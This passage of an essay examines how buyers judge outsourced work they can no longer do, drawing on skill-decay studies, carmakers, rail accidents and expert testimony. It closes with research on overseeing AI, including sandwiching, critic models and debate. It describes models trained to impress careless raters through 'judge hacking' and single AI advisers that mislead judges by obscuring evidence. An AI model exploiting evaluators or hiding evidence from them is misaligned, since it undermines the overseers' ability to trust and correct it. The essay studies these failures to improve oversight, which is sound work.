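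Two later experiments in the same paper are stronger evidence. In one, Kruger and Dunning had students grade other people's answers to a grammar test, and those who were worse at grammar graded less accurately. That result does not depend on the students' opinions of themselves, and it is closer to a buyer's problem. In the other, they taught students some logic, and weak students who improved also became better at recognising how limited their ability had been. Psychologists still argue about the size and cause of the effect. Wikipedia's *Dunning–Kruger effect* lists challenges from mathematical analyses and comparisons between cultures, and Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026) calls the idea "still-debated".

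Kruger and Dunning's view fits grammar well because avoiding a mistake and spotting one take nearly the same knowledge. Sudoku is the opposite case, since anyone can check a grid they couldn't have filled in. Judging a car dashboard involves both kinds of task. An engineer who foresees that a long panel fixed at both ends will creak is using the knowledge she would use to design it, but anyone can drive towards a low sun and look for reflections. The claim that practitioners judge better is therefore most plausible for faults that a buyer has to foresee from a drawing, and least plausible for faults that anyone can see in the finished car.

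### How quickly trained people forget

The circus creators were still working as creators, whereas the carmaker's former designers had stopped designing, so in their case it matters how long the skill lasts.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combines 178 results from more than fifty articles. In a typical study, researchers trained people on a task, tested them, and tested them again after a period without practice. The paper expresses the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary between people. A loss of 1 means the average person now does worse than about 84% of the group did just after training.

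| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

The losses are large and start early, but they don't grow steadily. People who had gone one to three months without practice had lost less than people who had gone a week. The rows come from different studies of different tasks, so they don't show how any one skill fades. Half the results come from the first week, and only three come from beyond a year, the period that concerns a carmaker. Arthur and colleagues' summary gives a loss of 1.4 after a year, slightly more than their own table shows. They also mistakenly describe this as performing at less than 92% of the earlier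 level. A loss of 1.4 means that the average person does worse than about 92% of the group did before.

People lost more on cognitive tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and more when the researchers scored accuracy (1.00) than when they scored speed (0.32). The larger losses are more relevant to people who check drawings, because that job is nearly all thinking and depends more on accuracy than speed.

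People in these studies lost slightly less on recognition tests than on recall tests (0.85 against 0.96). This is only weak evidence that judging, which may depend more on recognition, lasts longer than doing. The difference is small, and only 19 results came from recognition tests. Such a test might ask people to pick the right answer from a list, which is much easier than noticing that a specification has left something out.

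A newer review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), uses many more results, including some from longer gaps. It draws on 457 reports and estimates that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months when tested on accuracy, and after about 13 months when tested on speed. It covers only skills with a physical component. An earlier dissertation on the same subject, Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), leaves out multiple-choice tests because people may recognise a correct performance without being able to produce one. That is sensible in a study of performance, but it means we can infer little from these estimates about how long people can still judge.

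Most of the people in these studies were also beginners. About 88% of the results that Arthur and colleagues used came from laboratories, and many researchers stopped training as soon as a person completed the task once without a mistake. An engineer who has designed dashboards for fifteen years has practised far beyond that point. Psychologists generally expect this extra practice, called overlearning, to slow forgetting, though Arthur and colleagues had too few results to estimate by how much.

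### Airline pilots

Pilots may be the best comparison for experienced professionals. Cockpit automation has raised fears of deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine or another party now does the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a simulator and took away various automatic systems. All the pilots had learned to fly by hand and to navigate with radio beacons, but only two still practised hand-flying without any automatic guidance, and none practised navigating by beacon alone.

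The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. Their navigation was much worse. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum safe height. Only one completed the navigation exercise without a significant error. The pilots still knew how to work the radio equipment, but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next.

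Casner and colleagues also made some instruments fail after secretly switching off the warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, only 69% checked it against the other altimeters, and 75% followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned height. When the heading indicator failed, 56% worked out the problem. If carmakers' engineers are similar, they may still sense that a dashboard is not quite right, and so reject some bad work, long after they have lost much of their ability to find the cause.

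The pilots still supervised a computer doing their old job, much as a buyer's engineers supervise a supplier. During the flights, an experimenter asked them about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the differences between pilots. Casner and colleagues think that pilots who follow the computer's work closely may keep their skills, while those who don't may lose them. This is encouraging for a buyer whose engineers work through each drawing. But less able pilots may both daydream more and navigate worse.

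Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not say how fast the skills had faded, or even prove that these pilots had once been better. They cite an earlier experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and then stopped them flying for four months. These people, again newly trained, kept their hand-eye skills well, but their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly.

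### Weapons designers without successors

In nuclear weapons design, the danger is more that designers will leave without successors than that they will forget. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which designers pass on by working with younger ones. If design stopped and no new generation learned it, they say, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them.

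MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote three years after a moratorium on American nuclear tests began. The existing weapons would age and change, and somebody would have to decide whether each change mattered. But the people who had developed a weapon through to a full test would eventually leave or die. MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether written knowledge would be enough without those people, and how long judgement would last.

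In the 1980s, the Livermore weapons laboratory held that it could not be sure of ageing weapons without testing them. But Ray Kidder, one of its veteran designers, told Congress that the judgement of experienced designers, together with remaking old weapons, could keep the stockpile reliable, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*. The laboratory had a stake in continued testing, since tests were its main product. Kidder's view doesn't really conflict with MacKenzie and Spinardi's, because he was relying on experienced designers, while they were asking what happens when none are left.

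The weapons case is better evidence of how judgement could disappear than of whether it has, because without full tests nobody can count how often the younger designers are wrong. Carmakers can check their judgements more easily, since thousands of drivers use every dashboard.

### How long a firm's knowledge lasts

There is little direct evidence about firms. The fullest figures are still those Takeishi reports from the March 1999 supplier survey, which rated carmakers' knowledge out of 5.

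| Who develops the part | Answers | Component-specific knowledge | Architectural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker alone | 16 | 4.24 | 4.22 |
| Carmaker does basic design, supplier the detail | 128 | 3.61 | 3.89 |
| Supplier alone | 6 | 2.71 | 3.09 |

The figures contain two small errors that don't change the pattern. The groups add up to 150 answers instead of the stated 151, and the overall average for architectural knowledge is 3.78, although the three groups imply 3.89. A bigger problem is that this snapshot doesn't include when any carmaker stopped designing a part, so it can't be used to calculate how fast knowledge fades.

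Carmakers may outsource the parts they already understand least. The sales manager who complained about Automaker X told Takeishi that the firm had only recently begun to involve his company more in design, but that it had always been late with new technology. If he was right on both points, outsourcing can't have caused all of the firm's ignorance, and ignorance may have been one reason it outsourced.

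The most direct testimony on timing comes from Takeishi's engineer, who remembered "a few years" of good designs before his colleagues' knowledge faded. His account is more credible because he saw this happen and was admitting a weakness in his own firm. But he was speaking from memory, and only about "some components" at one carmaker. The early designs may also have been good because the supplier started with fresh ideas, which would have run out after a few years however much the carmaker knew.

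Staff turnover could also produce such a delay, even when engineers only move to another component within the same company. In 1997, Takeishi asked 63 engineers at eight carmakers about their careers. At the firms that rotated engineers most, few stayed on the same component for more than seven to ten years, while other firms kept them on one component for much longer.

Suppose four engineers, picked at random from the dashboard team, review each of the supplier's drawings. As in the earlier example, 8% of the team leaves each year, and no replacement has ever designed a dashboard. A second carmaker loses 16% a year because it also moves engineers to other parts of the car. The table shows how often at least one of the four reviewers has designed a dashboard.

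| Years since the carmaker stopped designing | 8% go each year | 16% go each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 54% |
| 15 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 57% | 12% |

For several years, almost every review includes someone who can spot the rigid panel, so the firm notices little change. After that, fewer reviews do, and the decline comes much sooner at the firm that moves its people around. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that one experienced reviewer is enough and that the others listen.

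The evidence that judgement fades quickly is strong only for people who have recently learned a task. They can lose a good deal within weeks or months. Experienced professionals seem to lose thinking skills more than hand skills, but nobody has shown how many years that takes. For firms, an estimate of "a few years" is plausible but rests mainly on one engineer's recollection.

A carmaker also needs to know why its judgement is fading, because the remedies differ. If its engineers are forgetting, they need practice. In experiments on teams, Arthur et al. (2025) found that a little individual practice did much to maintain a team's performance, but a little team practice did not do the same for individuals. That would favour having each engineer occasionally design something alone over sending the whole group to watch a supplier at work. If engineers are leaving, practice for the remaining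 veterans will not help for long, and the carmaker has to hire designers from elsewhere or train new ones while the veterans are still there to teach them.

Changing technology can make good judgement out of date much faster than forgetting or staff turnover can. Practising on dials will not prepare engineers for touchscreens, and veterans have nothing to teach about touchscreens either, so the whole team has to learn the new technology.

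## What tests and inspection can settle without understanding

If a carmaker's engineers have left, fallen behind or forgotten what they knew, the company might try to manage without their judgement. It could test what the supplier delivers, try it out in a few hundred cars, or pay somebody else to inspect it. How well this works depends largely on when a buyer can find out whether it got what it paid for.

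### Before purchase, in use, or hardly ever

Economists sort the qualities of goods by when a buyer can learn about them. A buyer can check a search quality, such as the colour of a coat, before paying. Buyers discover an experience quality, such as the taste of tinned fish, only through use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after ordinary use. A patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels much the same as one who has lost a diseased one, so neither can tell from experience whether the operation was necessary.

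A single component can have all three kinds of quality, as a car's braking system does.

| Quality of the brakes | When the carmaker can know | How |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, and fit with the wheel | Before ordering | Weigh and mount a sample |
| Stopping distance with cold brakes | Before ordering | Drive a prototype |
| Squeal, and how fast the pads wear | In use | Collect complaints and repair records |
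| Whether a seal fails once in ten million stops | Hardly ever | Run a very long test, or understand the seal |
| Whether a cheaper design would be as safe | Hardly ever | Pay somebody to design one |

Whether a brake's resistance to heat is a search quality or an experience quality depends on what the buyer knows as well as on the brake. Brakes lose power when they get very hot, for example on a long mountain descent. A carmaker that knows this can test for it before ordering by driving a prototype down a mountain. One that doesn't know may find out from its customers after the cars are sold.

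When failures are rare, replacing understanding with testing takes a very large number of trials. Suppose a carmaker wants to be 95% confident that its brakes fail no more than once in ten million stops. If it relies only on counting failures, it needs about 30 million stops without a failure, since the number of trials required is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. A test rig that makes one stop every 30 seconds would take more than 28 years. An engineer can shorten the test by using old fluid and extreme temperatures, but choosing those conditions requires understanding why seals fail.

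Trial use has the same limit. If 500 cars each make 50 stops a day for 120 days, they make 3 million stops in total. Brakes with ten times the target failure rate would then have about a 95% chance of failing at least once, but brakes with twice the target rate would probably not fail at all.

### Machine-checked proof

Testing replaces understanding most fully when a machine can check every step of the work, as it now can for some mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people can write a theorem and its proof for a computer to check. The computer accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and results already proved. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry", and the computer keeps track of these gaps. Quartz (2026) reported that the formal proofs of ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 contained no such gaps.

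A person can run a proof checker without understanding the proof, and the checker will almost certainly catch any false step. It also rejects many sound proofs, including nearly every proof in an ordinary mathematics journal, because they aren't spelled out completely. Authors can fix this by filling in the missing steps.

The checker does not test whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose somebody claims to have proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. One way to write this is that for every number *N* there is a prime *p*, larger than *N*, such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If whoever enters this in Lean leaves out "larger than *N*", the statement becomes trivial, because *p* = 3 works for every *N*. Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of this statement, but that proof would not show that there are infinitely many such pairs.

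Most people can see what is missing from that example. But a statement in research mathematics may depend on long chains of definitions, and only someone who knows the field would notice that one of them is slightly wrong. The checker takes over most of the job of accepting or rejecting delegated work, but people still have to write the specification.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a formal proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, people have to check more than 200 of them without a machine's help.

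OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A checker would reject a step with the wrong sign, so presumably nobody had formalised that argument. The revisions also dealt with citations, which Lean does not check.

Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its internal audit had found these problems, and that a company representative said about half the results were released without full verification. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but they include only those in which OpenAI found and acted on errors within a day, so the true error rate could be much higher. Outside mathematicians had not yet confirmed the results, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written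 Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed them.

With fewer results, people can do more of this work. OpenAI's staff helped formalise the ten proofs released in August, and the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* accepts responsibility for their correctness. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. That supports the view that judging work takes less time than doing it, although the 17 hours do not include the time independent mathematicians need to study the result.

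A correct proof may also be of little use to people who cannot follow it. A mathematician tried to read one of the 722 manuscripts, on a problem that had long interested him, and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal reviewer, according to an article in The Conversation summarised in 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). A formal proof could show him that the result was true, but he might still not understand why. Similarly, if a carmaker's brakes pass every test but nobody at the firm understands how they work, the firm will struggle to find the cause when they fail.

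A carmaker can't verify its brakes with a proof checker like Lean, because no set of axioms covers conditions such as wet leaves, worn tyres and a frightened driver.

### Tests that reject good work

Most buyers have to rely on a list of tests somebody wrote. Wei's claim that tests make code quick to check depends on the tests having "ample coverage" and also on their being right.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers have used to compare their systems. Each problem describes a real fault in a published program. An AI system writes a repair, and automated tests check whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because AI systems often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

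OpenAI audited the problems most likely to have bad tests, so the figure is probably lower for the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems had perfect tests, about 16% of the set would be flawed. Software engineers had already screened the problems, which is why the name includes "Verified".

A test can reject correct code, for example by requiring an error message with exact wording that the problem didn't specify. Someone who reads only the scores cannot tell this from a real failure. To discover that the test is wrong, someone has to read the rejected code and recognize that it works, which takes the knowledge the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

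The audit also found that leading AI systems had seen some of the problems during training. A carmaker faces a similar difficulty if a supplier knows exactly which tests the brakes must pass. The supplier can tune the brakes for those tests and neglect everything else, so the carmaker learns less from the tests each time it uses them.

### What Railtrack knew about its track

Rail track is hard for a buyer to judge by inspection because its flaws are hidden and develop slowly. On 17 October 2000, a rail broke under an express train travelling at 185 km/h near Hatfield, north of London. The derailment killed four people and injured more than 70. Railtrack, the private company that owned the track, had contracted out its maintenance there to Balfour Beatty. The rail was full of cracks from rolling contact fatigue, which is damage from wheels repeatedly pressing hard on the same metal.

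The official inquiry's 2006 report concluded that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail effectively, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty's work effectively. The engineer Roger Kemp quotes the report's passages on the Railtrack staff involved in auditing in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*. One manager said he could not follow discussions of some track work because they were too technical. Another, whose job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, said, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety".

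These striking admissions come from only two managers, and the investigators wrote only of "possible training deficiencies" among some of the auditing staff. The claim that Railtrack had handed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to contractors is Kemp's. The quoted findings do not show that the rail would have held if those two managers had been engineers.

Railtrack also lacked information that can be understood without engineering knowledge. The Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002) advised Railtrack to start installing systems that would give it access to facts such as the number of track defects, and let it keep them when it changed contractors. The report also recommended evaluating contractors more by watching their work and examining the results. Even a buyer with expert staff can hardly check a contractor's account of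 the track if it has no records of its own.

Railtrack used ultrasound to look for defects, but an interim official report quoted by BreakingNews.ie found that these methods did not appear to have been developed specifically for cracks of this kind. Someone who knows only that a rail passed inspection may think it safer than it is.

Still, somebody had already found that the rail was in poor condition, and the Investigation Board said that it should have been replaced or trains made to slow down. According to RSSB's *Remembering Hatfield*, the replacement was not due until months after the accident. Railtrack and its contractor may have misjudged how urgent the danger was, which would be a failure of understanding. But the Board also called for a review of perverse incentives in the contracts and for enough access to the track to maintain it, so money and timetables may have mattered as much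 as knowledge.

Expertise had not always been enough either. British Rail's technical centre had studied rolling contact fatigue in the 1970s, but Kemp says the problem never appeared in British Rail's requirements for new trains. He thinks it was too complicated to solve with a fixed rule in a specification, because it depended on decisions about wheels, suspension, track and cost that different people made over many years. He puts much of the blame on privatisation, which left nobody responsible for how wheels and rails acted together. In his account, the railway lacked architectural knowledge as well as knowledge of rails.

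Two months before the accident, the rail regulator Tom Winsor expressed alarm at the rising number of broken rails and found that Railtrack performed significantly worse than comparable networks, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Track record*. Counting broken rails and comparing the total with other countries' figures requires little knowledge of metallurgy. A buyer can learn from such a comparison that its contractors are doing poorly, but not which rail will break next.

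RSSB describes a fear after the accident that the same cracks could be present, undetected, in hundreds of miles of track. Blanket speed restrictions followed immediately. They were a sensible precaution, but they slowed trains on sound rails as well as cracked ones. After a disaster, a buyer that cannot tell good work from bad may have to treat all of it as bad.

A smaller accident, the low-speed derailment of a train from the Chalmerston colliery in Scotland in January 2006, gives clearer evidence of the buyer's ignorance. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2007) listed among the factors that Scottish Coal had no specialist knowledge or experience of track maintenance, and so could not ensure that its requirements were being met. It also criticised the maintenance arrangement for not clearly stating the standards. Unlike Railtrack, which took over a national railway's track, Scottish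 Coal was a mining company, so it may never have had this knowledge in the first place.

### Choosing between two experts

A buyer in Scottish Coal's position can hire someone who knows about track, but it has to choose that person and may have to decide what to believe when a second expert disagrees. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He considers five kinds of evidence, all of which a carmaker could use when two engineers disagree about whether a braking system is sound.

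The experts' arguments are one kind of evidence. Even if the carmaker can't follow them, Goldman thinks it can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. He warns that quick, smooth answers may reflect only practice at debating, especially when one of the speakers works in sales. The carmaker can also use the arguments to decide what to test. If a rival supplier says the brakes will overheat on a mountain, for example, the carmaker can test for that.

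Goldman also considers how many other experts agree. Here he uses probability to show that a second opinion may add nothing. Take the earlier example of 80 sound designs and 20 flawed ones, with an inspector who approves 90% of the sound designs and 10% of the flawed ones. The odds that a design is sound start at 4 to 1. The inspector's approval multiplies them by 90%/10%, or 9, so they become 36 to 1. If a second inspector also approves, the odds increase by a further factor of

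P(second approves | first approved, design sound) / P(second approves | first approved, design flawed).

| Second inspector | Factor | Odds that the design is sound | Share of approved designs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36 to 1 | 2.7% |
| Copies the first | 1 | 36 to 1 | 2.7% |
| Approves 95% of sound and 50% of flawed designs that the first approved | 1.9 | 68 to 1 | 1.4% |
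| Judges separately, just as accurately | 9 | 324 to 1 | 0.3% |

The carmaker should therefore care less about how many inspectors approve than about whether the second would notice a flaw the first missed. Two engineers who trained at the same supplier and read the same test report may be little better than one. A second inspector adds much more by running a separate test or looking for weaknesses in the first inspector's reasoning.

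Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about opinions that are not independent is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement may add evidence if she chose carefully whom to follow. If a cautious engineer has followed a colleague's advice for years, and would have stopped after a bad mistake, her agreement gives the carmaker some evidence that the colleague is reliable. The table's second row applies only to someone who would copy the first inspector just as readily when he was wrong.

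The two engineers' credentials and other experts' opinions of them are also evidence. Goldman treats a qualification as a sign that established experts were satisfied with someone's methods and knowledge. A qualification is reasonably good evidence of competence with familiar brakes, but the examiners may have trained before carmakers used software to control braking. A job title is even weaker evidence, as the case of Railtrack's quality manager shows.

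The carmaker can also look at the experts' interests. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to study more promising drugs, but the gap is large enough to make a buyer wary of an inspector paid by the supplier.

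Often, though, every available expert has something to gain. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do then. A carmaker that asks rival suppliers to criticise each other is in this position, but it can still learn from what they say against their own interests. If a competitor admits that a supplier's brakes are good, that is stronger evidence than the supplier's own praise. The carmaker can also reduce the problem by paying an independent inspector the same fee for either verdict. But if it drops inspectors only when they approve bad brakes, they will learn to reject good ones.

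Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. He argues that a novice who cannot judge an answer when it is given can sometimes judge it later, because time can make a question easier. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone who is there on that day will be able to see. Likewise, a driver who doesn't know how to stop a brake from sticking can tell that a mechanic's repair has worked. If the mechanic is repeatedly right when there were many possible wrong answers, luck becomes a poor explanation.

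Goldman grants that a novice often can't obtain an expert's track record. A juror can't investigate the expert witnesses. A carmaker has more time and better records. It could show the drawings of fifty old braking systems to an inspector who doesn't know how those brakes performed, and ask which ones gave trouble. Comparing the answers with the repair records would give the inspector's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

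Judging inspectors by their track records works for search and experience qualities, because the carmaker eventually finds out who was right. It doesn't work for credence qualities, because the records never show who was right. If no seal has failed yet, an inspector who passed a dangerous seal has the same perfect record as one who passed a safe seal. A track record also covers only the kinds of brakes the carmaker used to buy. An inspector who was right about forty-five of fifty hydraulic systems has earned some trust on the next hydraulic system, but much less on one that works by software.

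## Overseeing AI systems that do work people cannot do

A carmaker that no longer understands brakes can hire an inspector who does, but people who oversee AI systems may eventually have no such expert to hire. Even if a system writes programs or does research that no available person could match, the people in charge still have to say what they want, follow the work and decide what to accept.

Developers need good judgement even before anyone uses a system, because they train it on people's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that earn high ratings. If raters keep accepting the same kind of flaw, the model is trained to produce more of it, whereas a carmaker that accepts a bad dashboard has only one bad dashboard. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours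 whatever the raters reward. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that a model might learn to impress careless evaluators with answers containing recurring flaws that exploit human biases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls this "judge hacking".

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a project needs and how much it gets. To close the gap, an organisation needs expertise, labour and monitoring tools. It also has to be willing to use them, because it may have all three and still skip oversight to save time or money. Fiat had a similar problem when its car projects hardly used the component experts in its research centres.

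One response is to stop judging the work directly. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), which labels the idea as opinion, proposes that people review the decisions and requirements that changes to a program must satisfy, instead of every change an AI system makes. The decisions and requirements are shorter and far fewer than the changes, and automatic checks would cover the rest. This is close to Fiat's original plan to specify systems and leave their insides to suppliers, and it shares the weakness that written requirements may leave something out.

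Most research on scalable oversight tries to help people judge the work itself, usually with the help of other AI systems.

### Testing a method while experts are still available

If nobody can judge a piece of work, nobody can tell whether a new method of judging it has succeeded. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that an AI model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people work with the model, without expert help, until they are convinced the results are reliable. Experts then check the results. If the non-experts did nearly as well as experts would have, their method might also work later on tasks that have no experts.

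Cotra gives the example of medical advice. A language model has learned from a great deal of medical research, but also from a great deal of nonsense. People without medical training would try to get it to give only sound advice, and doctors would grade the result.

The early experiments on scalable oversight, from 2022 to 2024, used much weaker models than those of 2026, but their designs are still useful. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version of sandwiching with two sets of four-choice questions. One set came from school, university and professional exams. The other tested understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story. Participants answered 100 questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes, and a different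 100 alone.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people closed about 55% of the gap to the experts on exam questions and 63% on story questions. They also did better than the model alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers. They asked it for facts and definitions before asking about the question as a whole, and they cleared the conversation and asked again to see whether the answer changed. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. A good buyer does much the same in meetings with a supplier's engineers.

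The participants also became more confident, and sometimes too confident. Their average confidence on exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. When Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers, the group was 99% confident, the maximum on the scale, on 84 of the exam questions. Only 81% of those answers were right, though they were the ones the group would have been least inclined to check.

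The conditions were also easier than a real overseer's. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The results cover only four people per task because the researchers dropped one participant from each group who, without help, did far better than the others. The 90% given for experts on the exam questions is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would score, which nobody had measured.

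### Getting an AI system to point out flaws

Leike's hope that people could judge a flaw more easily than find it rested partly on work he did with Saunders and colleagues. They trained a model to write criticisms of summaries, then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in a summary of a long passage, either alone or with eight of the model's criticisms in front of them.

Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and recorded. The judges could therefore be scored against a known set of flaws, which the studies of carmakers lack. People working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and people with the model's criticisms found it 45% of the time. That is a large improvement, but people with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

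The writers of the misleading summaries judged a similar share of criticisms valid whether people worked alone (73%) or had help (71%). But people with help made more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones. The published averages imply that valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. Someone who rejects work whenever it is criticized would therefore reject more sound work too.

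In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied computer programs rather than summaries. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They trained CriticGPT, a model that reviews code, on this material and compared its reviews with those of contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

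CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with errors that ChatGPT itself had made, people preferred the AI-written review to the human one in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues say the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. The second reason was their lack of knowledge of particular subjects, such as a specialised software library, and the third was the difficulty of the bugs. On this account, a firm whose engineers miss flaws in a supplier's drawings should perhaps give them more time before it concludes that they know too little.

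CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, far more often than people did. When contractors edited its reviews, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs. The contractors contributed mainly by removing bad criticisms, which they could do only because they understood the code well enough to tell that a supposed bug was harmless.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without any criticism, a second rater lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the critic had found something. The 24% figure also means that about three-quarters of the critic's reports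 did not lead to a much lower rating.

The programs in this study were short, and the bugs people inserted differed from the ones AI systems make. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce others. If every rater reads comments from the same critic, their ratings may all be biased in the same direction, and training on them could make the model worse.

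### Debate before a weaker judge

A criticism can be wrong, and the judge may not know enough to tell. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers. Each sees what the other has written and can answer it, and after a few rounds a less capable judge picks a winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent looking for its weak points.

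*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with science-fiction stories. Over three rounds, debaters who had the story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge did not have the story, but a program marked each quotation that really appeared in it. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

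| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

A judge who always believed the single adviser would have been right half the time, and the AI judges did hardly better. People were better at questioning a lone adviser, but they still made nearly twice as many mistakes as people who watched a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an explanation from experiments by Michael and colleagues, where many of the errors people made with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring that evidence up.

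Persuasiveness had opposite effects in the two arrangements. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because arguing well helped the debater with the right answer more than the opponent. When they made the single adviser more persuasive, the judges became less accurate. The second result should worry a carmaker whose engineers learn about a part from one articulate supplier.

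The judges in that experiment could have understood the story but had not seen it, so they were more like a carmaker that has not seen the test report than one that cannot follow it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations, using AI judges on nine tasks that included mathematics, science and logic. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, judges also did better with debate than when they answered alone. But when both sides had the same information and the judge was the weaker model, debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone. People overseeing very capable AI systems will often be in this second situation.

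The single adviser is also easy for debate to outperform, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because few real advisers are wrong half the time. So they also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges then believed it equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. Their hit rate therefore equalled their false-alarm rate, and the flawed share of the work they accepted was the same as if nobody had judged it. When one side of a debate could choose its answer, judges accepted right answers slightly less often than with the single adviser but rejected wrong ones much more often.

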